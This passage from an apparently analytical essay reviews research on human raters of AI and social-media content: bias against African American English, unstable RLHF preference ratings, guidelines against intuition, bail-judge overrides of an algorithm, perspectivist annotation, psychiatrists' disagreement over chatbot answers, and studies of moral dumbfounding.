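The best-known evidence of such prejudice concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Sap et al. (2019) found that in several widely used hate-speech datasets, posts with features of the dialect tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

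A correlation like this could arise if the posts in the dialect were ruder. Sap et al. therefore told raters a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race before they rated it, and these raters were significantly less likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. The words had not changed, so part of the original reaction probably came from misreading the dialect. Some raters may also have held back because they didn't want to seem prejudiced.

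In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and another group of colleagues linked such ratings to raters' beliefs. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Because the same people were too harsh on one kind of post and too lenient on the other, a general instruction to be stricter or more lenient could not correct both errors. As Röttger and colleagues point out, one of the studies had 641 raters but only 15 posts, so it is stronger evidence about raters than about the range of posts they might rate.

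This is good evidence against trusting a reaction just because a rater sincerely has it. It is weaker evidence for guidelines, because some of the datasets with biased labels came with written definitions of hate speech. Defenders of guidelines can reply that those definitions were too short, and the Röttger experiment supports them, since only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. But Röttger and colleagues also report that targeted instructions reduced racial bias in Sap's work without eliminating it.

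All of these studies are about tweets and predate the widespread use of chatbots. More recent work examines whether raters have stable opinions about AI outputs at all.

### Answers made up on the spot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on raters' choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of those choices express no real preference. They start from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that many poll respondents gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. This suggests that these respondents had no opinion and answered out of politeness or embarrassment.

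Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer of this kind a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and from a measurement artifact, which arises when the rater misreads the task. A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and under different wording, predict what the person does, and fit with their related views.

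The researchers checked for instability by comparing the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the rater had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. These proportions describe only ratings that had already proved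 unstable, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended heavily on whether the researchers thought the content gave anyone a reason to care.

Rewording a prompt also changed some ratings. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

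The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Both results are evidence against the assumption that rater errors cancel out. They don't establish that the more consistent raters were right, because nobody checked the ratings against actual harm. Part of the pattern could also come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce better models.

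Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by choosing a particular type of rater. A consistency check also can't detect a prejudice that a rater applies consistently.

These findings apply most directly to ratings that people had to give. A rater who must score a reply to "Hello" will choose a number even if they have no reaction to it, whereas a rater who volunteers that something is wrong has at least reacted to something. Requiring raters to answer "Does this make you uncomfortable?" for every item could turn volunteered reactions into forced answers and create the problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

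### Rules that people can contest

Even if moderators' feelings were perfectly accurate, one could object that relying on them makes moderators less accountable. A user whose post is removed only because a moderator felt uneasy has no stated reason to dispute. If the moderator relied on a written rule, the user can read the rule and argue that the post doesn't break it or that the rule is bad. If the user persuades the platform to rewrite the rule, later decisions will change too.

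Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines make the belief chosen for a dataset visible, so people can review and challenge it. Douek (2019) makes a related argument about Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. Douek argues that public reasoning about disputed decisions can help people in a community with differing values accept rules they still think are wrong. In the 1970s, the American judge Marvin Frankel similarly asked Congress for impersonal sentencing rules, so that a prison term would depend less on which judge imposed it.

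People can contest a rule only if they can see it. Röttger and colleagues note that a 300-page set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators came from a whistleblower in 2021. The argument is also about what justifies a decision, not what prompts someone to look more closely. A platform could let moderators flag a post on a feeling but require a reviewer to give a reason before removing it. It could then check how many of each moderator's flags survive review, which would make the feelings partly correctable even though nobody can argue with them directly.

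### Prejudiced rules and missing outcomes

The people who write guidelines have prejudices too, and a prejudiced rule affects every decision made under it. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people do not help write them. For example, a rule that any post containing a certain slur is offensive would penalise Black users who use the word among friends. Sibony and Sunstein similarly concede that algorithms remove noise but can add bias if their training data are biased.

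Defenders can say that prejudice written into a guideline is at least easier to find. Anyone with the rule can apply it to posts in two dialects and compare the results, much as Davidson and colleagues did with their classifiers, but the advantage exists only if somebody does this.

A more serious problem for the argument from Meehl is that formulas proved useful when tested against known outcomes. Burgess could study parole records to find which facts went with reoffending. Most rubrics have no comparable record of outcomes behind them. Recht distinguishes mechanical rules, which are any fixed procedure, such as an income limit for a tax credit, from actuarial rules, which are based on how often something happened in the past. The rubric weights in Gunjal and colleagues' method are mechanical, and nobody derived them from data on harm to users. Meehl's evidence supports replacing a rater's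 judgment with a formula fitted to outcomes, but gives much less support to replacing it with a list of criteria that a team thought sensible.

Meehl also limited the claim to questions with a few possible answers and thought open-ended ones required expertise. "Will this person break parole?" has only a few possible answers, but "Is anything wrong with this answer?" is open-ended, at least until somebody has listed what could be wrong. Even a well-fitted formula becomes less accurate as the world changes, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. Guidelines for AI outputs could become outdated much faster, because each new model may fail in new ways.

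### Judges who overrule the formula

Bail decisions have outcomes that can be checked, so they can be used to test directly whether people add anything when they depart from a formula. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw the scores and other information that the algorithm didn't use, and could overrule the recommendation. By law, they could consider only the same risks the algorithm scored.

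A lenient judge will release more people who go on to offend, even if that judge is excellent at telling who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for instance, they compared the results with those expected from releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They could do this using the results of judges who had released more of the same kinds of defendant, because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random.

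On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges, who were much more numerous, gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while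 on release.

Most of what raters feel is probably less informed than a bail judge's opinion. Judges can usually give reasons for an override, and the system they work in records whether defendants come back. New arrests are also an imperfect measure, since they depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest. Still, the study is a reason not to treat raters as interchangeable. If one rater in ten could reliably detect hidden problems, discomfort might still appear useless in a test of the whole group.

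Finding such a rater would require a record of past flags and their outcomes. The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, and the only notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Without such a record, a developer has no comparable way to identify the good raters, and the average result is then a strong argument against letting raters overrule the guidelines.

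## The view that rater disagreement reflects differing values

People who hold the first two views assume that each item has a right answer, and they disagree about whether a rater's feeling is a good guide to it. Some researchers doubt that every item has one. Two people can understand a joke about religion equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive, because one cares more about reverence and the other about free speech. A guideline that makes them agree removes information about the raters rather than about a defect in the joke.

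If rater disagreement usually reflects differing values, a rater's unexplained discomfort should predict objections from people with similar values. It should persist after a second reading and after the rater learns any extra facts about the item. It should be a poor predictor of harms that everybody would recognise afterwards, such as an injury from bad medical advice.

### Disagreement as data

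Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a change in how researchers treat conflicting labels. The older practice is to average the labels or take a majority vote, which assumes that all raters are measuring the same truth with some error. Perspectivism, a term from work by Valerio Basile and colleagues, treats the variation as information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that genuine variation can come from disagreement, from subjectivity or from an item that has several plausible answers. The older practice is still common, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call it a "consensus trap" in their review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025.

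An early argument for perspectivism came from a medical annotation task rather than a moral one. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence described how people used DDT in the Second World War to control the insects that spread typhus, because antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but a more literal reader will not, because the sentence doesn't state it. The raters disagreed, which correctly indicated that the sentence was unclear.

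Aroyo and Welty list "Detailed Guidelines Help" among seven myths about annotation. In their experience, more precise guidelines eliminated disagreement without improving quality, because they forced raters to make choices they might not think valid. One set of guidelines from 2002 required raters to treat geographical relations as fixed. Given a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here to get away from the chaos" in the US capital, raters who followed the guidelines had to record that she was located in the capital.

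These examples support the claim that guidelines can discard information, but here the information is about the sentence's ambiguity, which is a property of the item, much like the hidden problems in the first view. Perspectivists often discuss ambiguity and differing values together, so evidence that disagreement is informative doesn't by itself show that differing values cause the disagreement.

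Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment that bears more directly on values. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that people were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. Fleisig and colleagues infer that raters consider the consequences of their judgements, such as somebody being penalised for an outfit. Raters who differ about how serious a punishment would be could then give different labels even if they agree about what they see.

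### Safety ratings from a large, varied crowd

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to study disagreement closely. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters from several age and ethnic groups judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating from that rater. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

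In-house experts, who also write guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. Only the experts saw a safety problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Rastogi and colleagues found the opposite with AI-generated images, where trained professionals passed many images that a larger group considered harmful.

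Part of the gap probably comes from the majority vote, which can hide a large minority of raters who saw a problem. Those raters might have different values from the rest, but they might also have understood the questions differently or been careless. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to distinguish sincere beliefs from errors.

### Moral concerns and offence in 21 countries

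To test whether values explain the differences, researchers have to measure values separately from the ratings. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated 40 English social media comments, including five control items, for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Participants then completed a 36-statement questionnaire about the six moral concerns that Wang and colleagues looked for in raters' comments on images.

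Average scores ranged from 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries, to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Giving half of the participants a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the regional differences but did not eliminate them. A short definition also did little in the Röttger experiment, so detailed guidelines might have narrowed the differences much further.

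People who cared more about protecting others from harm, or about purity, tended to find comments more offensive. Someone whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points higher, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points. Both concerns accounted for part of the regional differences. This is direct evidence that values influence ratings, but the effects are small. Everyone read the comments in English, so some of the regional differences could come from how well people recognised slang or sarcasm.

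A simple model helps to show what such studies can and can't attribute to values. It splits rater $i$'s score for item $j$ into parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how strict the rater is across all items, $v_j$ is how bad raters generally find the item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything left over. Using a more elaborate version of this model, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variation in scores to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions, so a rater's country is a poor guide to what they will find offensive.

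The 39.5% does not measure the share that comes from values. A rater may be strict because they care about harm or because they prefer the upper end of a scale, which Sibony and Sunstein call level noise. The figure also leaves out some differences in values. If a rater is strict about blasphemy and relaxed about swearing, the two tendencies partly cancel in $u_i$, and the difference between them ends up in $\varepsilon_{ij}$ with the random errors.

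Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested cultural values on a wider range of data. They found only eight suitable datasets that recorded raters' countries as well as their demographics, including the one from the 21-country study. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. They then added the rater's zone to a model like the one above.

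In six of the eight datasets, including the rater's cultural zone improved predictions even after the model accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. On average, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by slightly less than 5%. Culture therefore has some influence, but nearly all of the difference in strictness between raters remains unexplained.

Averages can hide larger differences on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their position on the two scales, and estimated that in most of the datasets, only one group would consider about 10% of items unsafe. *D3CODE* (2024), the published dataset from the 21-country study, includes an angry comment saying that the Roman Catholic Church should "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive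 countries did.

The 10% is a rough estimate because it includes groups with as few as three raters. If two of the three call an item unsafe, the method gives a probability of 0.69 that most of the group would agree. That is enough to classify the item as culturally sensitive if the other groups are clearly unconcerned, so some items must have been classified this way only because of who happened to rate them. A stricter threshold lowers the share to about 3%.

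### Inferring each rater's rules

A developer who finds that raters disagree needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Raters who misread the task need clearer instructions, a vague policy needs rewriting, and a conflict of values needs a decision about whose view should count. Asking every rater for reasons is slow, and people's explanations of their own judgments can be wrong. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study from Apple, instead infer each rater's rules from the labels. They call the results Annotator Policy Models, and build them in four steps:

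1. A language model goes through texts and lists concepts relevant to safety. The researchers merge near-duplicates, which left 483 concepts in their first list. For DICES they made a new list, with concepts for what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: changing the subject".
2. Software marks each concept as present (1) or absent (0) in each text. The concepts are meant to be factual, so "mentions a weapon" qualifies but "is dangerous" does not.
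3. An algorithm finds a simple rule that reproduces one rater's labels. The rule might be "unsafe if the text has concepts A and B together, or concept C". A text that triggers no part of the rule is safe.
4. The researchers compare the rules of different raters, or a rater's rule with one fitted to the experts' labels. The parts that only one rule contains suggest why the two sets of labels differ.

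To check the method, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The parts unique to the first rater's rule were all about drugs, and the parts unique to the second's were all about weapons. In a broader test, rules of this kind correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels that five AI raters gave to new texts.

When Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to DICES, they found that some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user was abusive, even if the chatbot replied well. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so the researchers classified this as a misreading. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough, so the researchers attributed this to vagueness. To look for differing values, they fitted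 rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. Millennials, for example, objected when the chatbot responded kindly to a user who believed in a flat earth and then asked about Mount Everest, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The algorithm finds the rules, but a person has to decide what each one means. Disagreement over changing the subject counts as policy vagueness when it is between individuals and as a difference in values when it is between age groups, although the behaviour is the same. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurry, since clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. Even the apparent misreading could reflect a sincere view that a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with someone abusive.

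The method could still be useful when raters can't explain their discomfort, because it doesn't require an explanation. If a rater dislikes a combination of flattery and advice but can't put that into words, the combination could appear in the fitted rule, and the developer could consider adding it to the guidelines. This works only if the concept list includes the relevant concepts. If a rater responds to a feature that isn't on the list, the rater will look inconsistent, or the fitted rule will use a listed concept that tends to occur with that feature.

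### Three psychiatrists

We might expect experts to agree more than a crowd, especially when lives are at risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists each scored the answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

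Reliability for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the criteria. With all the criteria pooled it was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers involving suicide, self-harm or hallucinations than about those involving attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

The disagreement followed a pattern. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clear the chatbot was about its limits. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4 on this criterion. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that an answer had to explicitly remind users they were talking to an AI to get a high score. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, Rater A put avoiding direct harm first,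 Rater B wanted answers that would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, and Rater C stressed cultural context.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a number that reflects nobody's judgment. More raters wouldn't solve this. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 25 similar psychiatrists' scores would have a reliability of about 0.9, but it would still be a compromise between those philosophies.

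The evidence that differing philosophies explain the disagreement is good on the question of limits and weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how consistent each one's ratings were. With only three raters, it is also hard to tell a philosophy from a personal habit. The paper describes the harm scales inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with 5 as the most harmful, so it is unclear whether Rater C, who gave the highest scores on these scales, thought the answers very dangerous or very safe.

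A clearer rubric would also have reduced some of the disagreement. If it had specified whether an answer must include an explicit reminder, Raters A and C would have been much closer on that criterion. Whoever wrote that rule would have had to overrule one of them, but prescriptive guidelines are meant to settle such disagreements.

The three philosophies also involve beliefs about facts, not only values. Rater B worried that a cold but safe answer would make a person close the chat and not try again, a prediction that could be tested by a study that followed users. Rater B also said that "there's no blood test for a good response". That is true on the day of the rating, but whether people later sought help or harmed themselves is a matter of fact. Some of the apparent conflict of values may be disagreement about consequences that nobody has measured.

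### Minority raters as better witnesses

A rater in the minority may also notice something that the others lack the experience to see. The dissent is then evidence about the item, as the first view holds, even though it varies with the rater's background.

Fleisig and colleagues' position paper separates two meanings of "bias" that people often confuse. A rater whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If a comment contains an insult that only members of one community recognise, the outlier may be the rater who labelled it correctly. An unrepresentative rating pool makes this problem worse. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger people who do online rating work.

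Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms the group, because they have relevant experience and would bear the harm. Their dataset had five raters per comment, so if a group makes up 5% of the raters, about 77% of comments will have no rater from that group. They therefore trained one model to identify whom a comment targets and another to predict how a particular person would rate it, based on the person's demographics and answers to a short survey about online experiences. The average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating fell to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters.

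The result shows that the group's ratings are partly predictable, so they aren't just noise. It doesn't show that the group is right, because the only standard was the group's own ratings. A prejudiced group's ratings could be equally predictable. To test whether targeted people are better witnesses, researchers could check whether their ratings predict later events, such as users leaving a platform or threats being carried out, better than other people's ratings do.

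An easier way to distinguish perception from values is to give the other raters the missing information. If they change their minds, the original disagreement was at least partly about facts. Raters did change their minds when Sap et al. told them a tweet's dialect, becoming less likely to label it offensive. People with relevant experience can correct false alarms as well as missed harms.

Explanation will not resolve every disagreement. In another of Saakyan and colleagues' examples, a comment congratulates Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but only one of five from secular countries that emphasise survival did. Both groups probably understood the comment but differ about values. That difference doesn't make the comment harmless to gay people in Uganda, and a developer who records the split still has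 to decide what to do about it.

### When a difference of values is a mistake

Critics of perspectivism object that it can excuse plain errors. If every dissenting label expresses a perspective, a developer has no grounds for correcting a rater who misread the question, clicked at random or gave the same item very different scores. The DICES researchers excluded about 15% of their raters, so even perspectivists don't accept every label.

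Fleisig and colleagues answer that projects can screen out bad work without using agreement as the test. They can include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or repeat some items and look for raters who contradict themselves. Aroyo and Welty compare raters with one another, but flag only those who consistently disagree with the crowd and have no like-minded colleagues. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The method protects a minority with several members in the pool, but it would penalise a lone rater whose rare experience might help them notice a problem that nobody else can see.

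These checks work well against carelessness, but none of them will catch a prejudice that is consistent and widely shared. To exclude it, a project has to decide that some views don't count. Fleisig and colleagues accept this and recommend that projects state openly which disagreements they will allow. The limits are easy to set in their example, where raters may label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". For hate speech, setting limits means deciding which moral views to overrule. A perspectivist project therefore needs written guidelines too, though they may leave more room for raters to differ.

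## Whether a moral reaction can be reliable without reasons

Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's answer as wrong but can tell a supervisor only that it feels wrong. People who trust raters' discomfort give little weight to the missing reason, because skilled people often can't write down the rule they follow. Those who favour strict guidelines suspect that there is no reason to find. Psychologists have argued about such cases since 2000, mostly using a story about a brother and sister who have sex on holiday.

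### Judgment first, reasons afterwards

For decades, most psychologists who studied morality assumed that people reason their way to a verdict. Jonathan Haidt, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), reversed the order. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, the verdict usually arrives first, as a flash of approval or disapproval, and reasoning follows if somebody asks for it. The model has six links:

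1. A person hears about an act, and a judgment of it appears in their mind without effort.
2. They search for arguments that support the judgment they have already made.
3. They put those arguments to other people, who change their minds only if the arguments trigger new intuitions in them.
4. People also adopt the judgments of friends and allies without hearing any argument.
5. Occasionally, someone reasons their way to a conclusion that overrides their first intuition.
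6. Occasionally, someone imagines another person's position and so has a second intuition that conflicts with the first.

Haidt thinks the last two are rare, and compares the ordinary reasoner to a lawyer building a case. If he is right, a rater's written explanation may be a poor record of what caused the rating. Asking for one could even change the rating. Haidt cites experiments in which people who had to look for reasons temporarily changed their attitudes. The fourth link also matters for rating projects. Raters who compare answers in a training session may converge because a respected colleague has taken a side, even if nobody has given a good argument.

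Haidt's model does not imply that intuitions are wise. He presents it as an account of how people judge, not of how they should, and cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that moral intuitions often lead to bad results in public policy and the courts. The evidence for lawyerly reasoning is also limited. Steve Guglielmo points out in the review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) that most of it concerns people's flattering beliefs about themselves, whereas people making moral judgments usually have no personal stake. But he accepts that people's moral judgments can bias their later reasoning.

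### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's model is a small interview study by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*. They gave about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia three stories to judge. In one, Heinz steals a drug to save his dying wife. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated human body. In the third, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers also asked the students to drink juice that had briefly contained a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls.

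The researchers expected students to reason about Heinz, whose story weighs theft against saving a life. They wrote the incest and cannibalism stories to rule out harm, so that the usual reasons for condemning such acts would not apply. An interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student said that Julie might have a deformed child, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how the students tried one argument after another, laughed nervously and grew frustrated. Many ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as being stubborn and puzzled in maintaining a judgment without supporting reasons.

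At first, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end of the interview 32% did. Not all of the other 68% had run out of reasons. In the thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, the psychologist Cillian McHugh notes that the researchers never reported how many students they considered dumbfounded, or which response would qualify. The study also never went through peer review. Both problems make it weak evidence for a finding that moral psychologists have cited for a quarter of a century.

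### Did the students have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that the relationship would not suffer averaged only 25, and the claim that nobody would face bad consequences averaged 20.

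The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of those who heard the interviewer's counterarguments changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 rejected at least one of the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. Most of those asked about this contradiction said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

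Some students had also dropped reasons that the counterarguments did not address, such as that the act *could* have harmed the pair. If someone drives home drunk and hits nobody, we can still call it reckless, because the lack of injury does not show that the drive was safe.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. They counted a student as lacking reasons only if the student believed the story's assurances and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had disapproved of Julie and Mark. When the researchers interviewed these four about the inconsistency, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

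The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as the figure of one in 53 suggests. Only 14 students could have qualified as dumbfounded, and four of them initially did. Interviewers then pressed those four to be consistent, although Royzman and colleagues had attributed the earlier result to social pressure. Stephen Butterfill, in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, adds that Björklund and colleagues originally predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboo acts than over a case like Heinz's. A study that uses only the incest story can't test that prediction.

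McHugh and several co-authors have since run the largest studies of dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), they repeated the interviews, and participants admitted having no reason in 17% of responses. In *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020), they argued that agreeing with a reason someone else offers doesn't show that the reason produced the judgment. Their example is a man who refuses to go swimming because getting changed is too much effort. When his friend mentions that the beach will be crowded, he says "Yeah exactly!", but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

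They therefore excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and given it in their own words when explaining their verdict. A further version required people who appealed to harm to apply the principle consistently, for example by also condemning boxing and contact sports. In the largest study, 502 people read the story and the counterarguments, then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason".

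| People excluded | Number left | Chose "can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who had also given that reason in their own words | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but harm counts only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 (20%) |

The boxing test is too strict, because a person can accept boxing, where people agree to a known risk for the sake of a sport, without accepting every risky act. But the result doesn't depend on this objection, since even under Royzman's criteria (second row), 11% of the remaining participants said they had no reason. Those criteria also excluded 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, because they were counted as having a reason to condemn it. So the principles people endorse are a poor guide to what drives their verdicts.

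Of the 377 people who still called the act wrong, 88 (just under a quarter) admitted they had no reason. Dumbfounding therefore does occur, but much less often than the early accounts implied, and most people who condemn the act say they can defend their view.

This inability to give reasons also isn't confined to taboos or to Western students. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several stories to people in China and India and to a mainly Middle Eastern and North African group. Among 181 Indian participants, 24% could give no reason for condemning the cannibalism and 18% for condemning the incest. The figure for Heinz was 11%, but it was 26% for a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, an act that clearly causes harm. The researchers suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong through repetition, as they learn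 other categories, and have no reason ready if they have never had to discuss one.

### Losing the argument and being right

Royzman's interviews are the clearest warning for rating projects, because the students went on believing that the pair would come to harm after they had stopped saying so. A supervisor who asks an uneasy rater "no criterion is broken, so what's the problem?" is doing roughly what the interviewer did, and the rater may likewise withdraw the objection while still expecting the answer to hurt someone. If the project keeps only the objections that raters don't withdraw in such a conversation, it will select for confidence and skill in argument as well as accuracy.

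The students' condemnation of the incest in the story seems mistaken only if we accept the story's stipulation that it was harmless. In real families, incest often does serious damage, so a person who condemns it on sight will usually be right about the danger, even if they can't say what is wrong in an invented harmless case. Raters have no guarantee that a chatbot's answer is harmless, so they may be right to object to one that encourages a lonely user to confide only in the chatbot, even though that particular user might come to no harm.

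Some raters may be answering a larger question than the one on the form. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch found that people in Madagascar also cannot explain why incest is wrong. The two researchers think these people, and perhaps the American students too, have in mind what society would be like if it allowed incest, so a question about two individuals misses the point. A chatbot gives similar answers to many people, and a rater might sensibly dislike what would happen if it always answered this way, while seeing nothing wrong with the single reply on the screen. A form could ask raters directly what they think would happen if the chatbot always answered this way.

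The dumbfounding studies undermine the inference that someone who can't defend a moral verdict has detected nothing. But none of this is evidence that such verdicts are usually right. The studies measured whether people could give reasons, and nobody could check the verdicts, because Julie and Mark are fictional.

### Does a bad smell make people harsher?

If moral reactions are feelings, feelings from another source might distort them. A rater who had just eaten something unpleasant, or who worked next to a dirty kitchen, would then condemn more of what they read. Psychologists call this incidental disgust, because it has nothing to do with the act people are judging.

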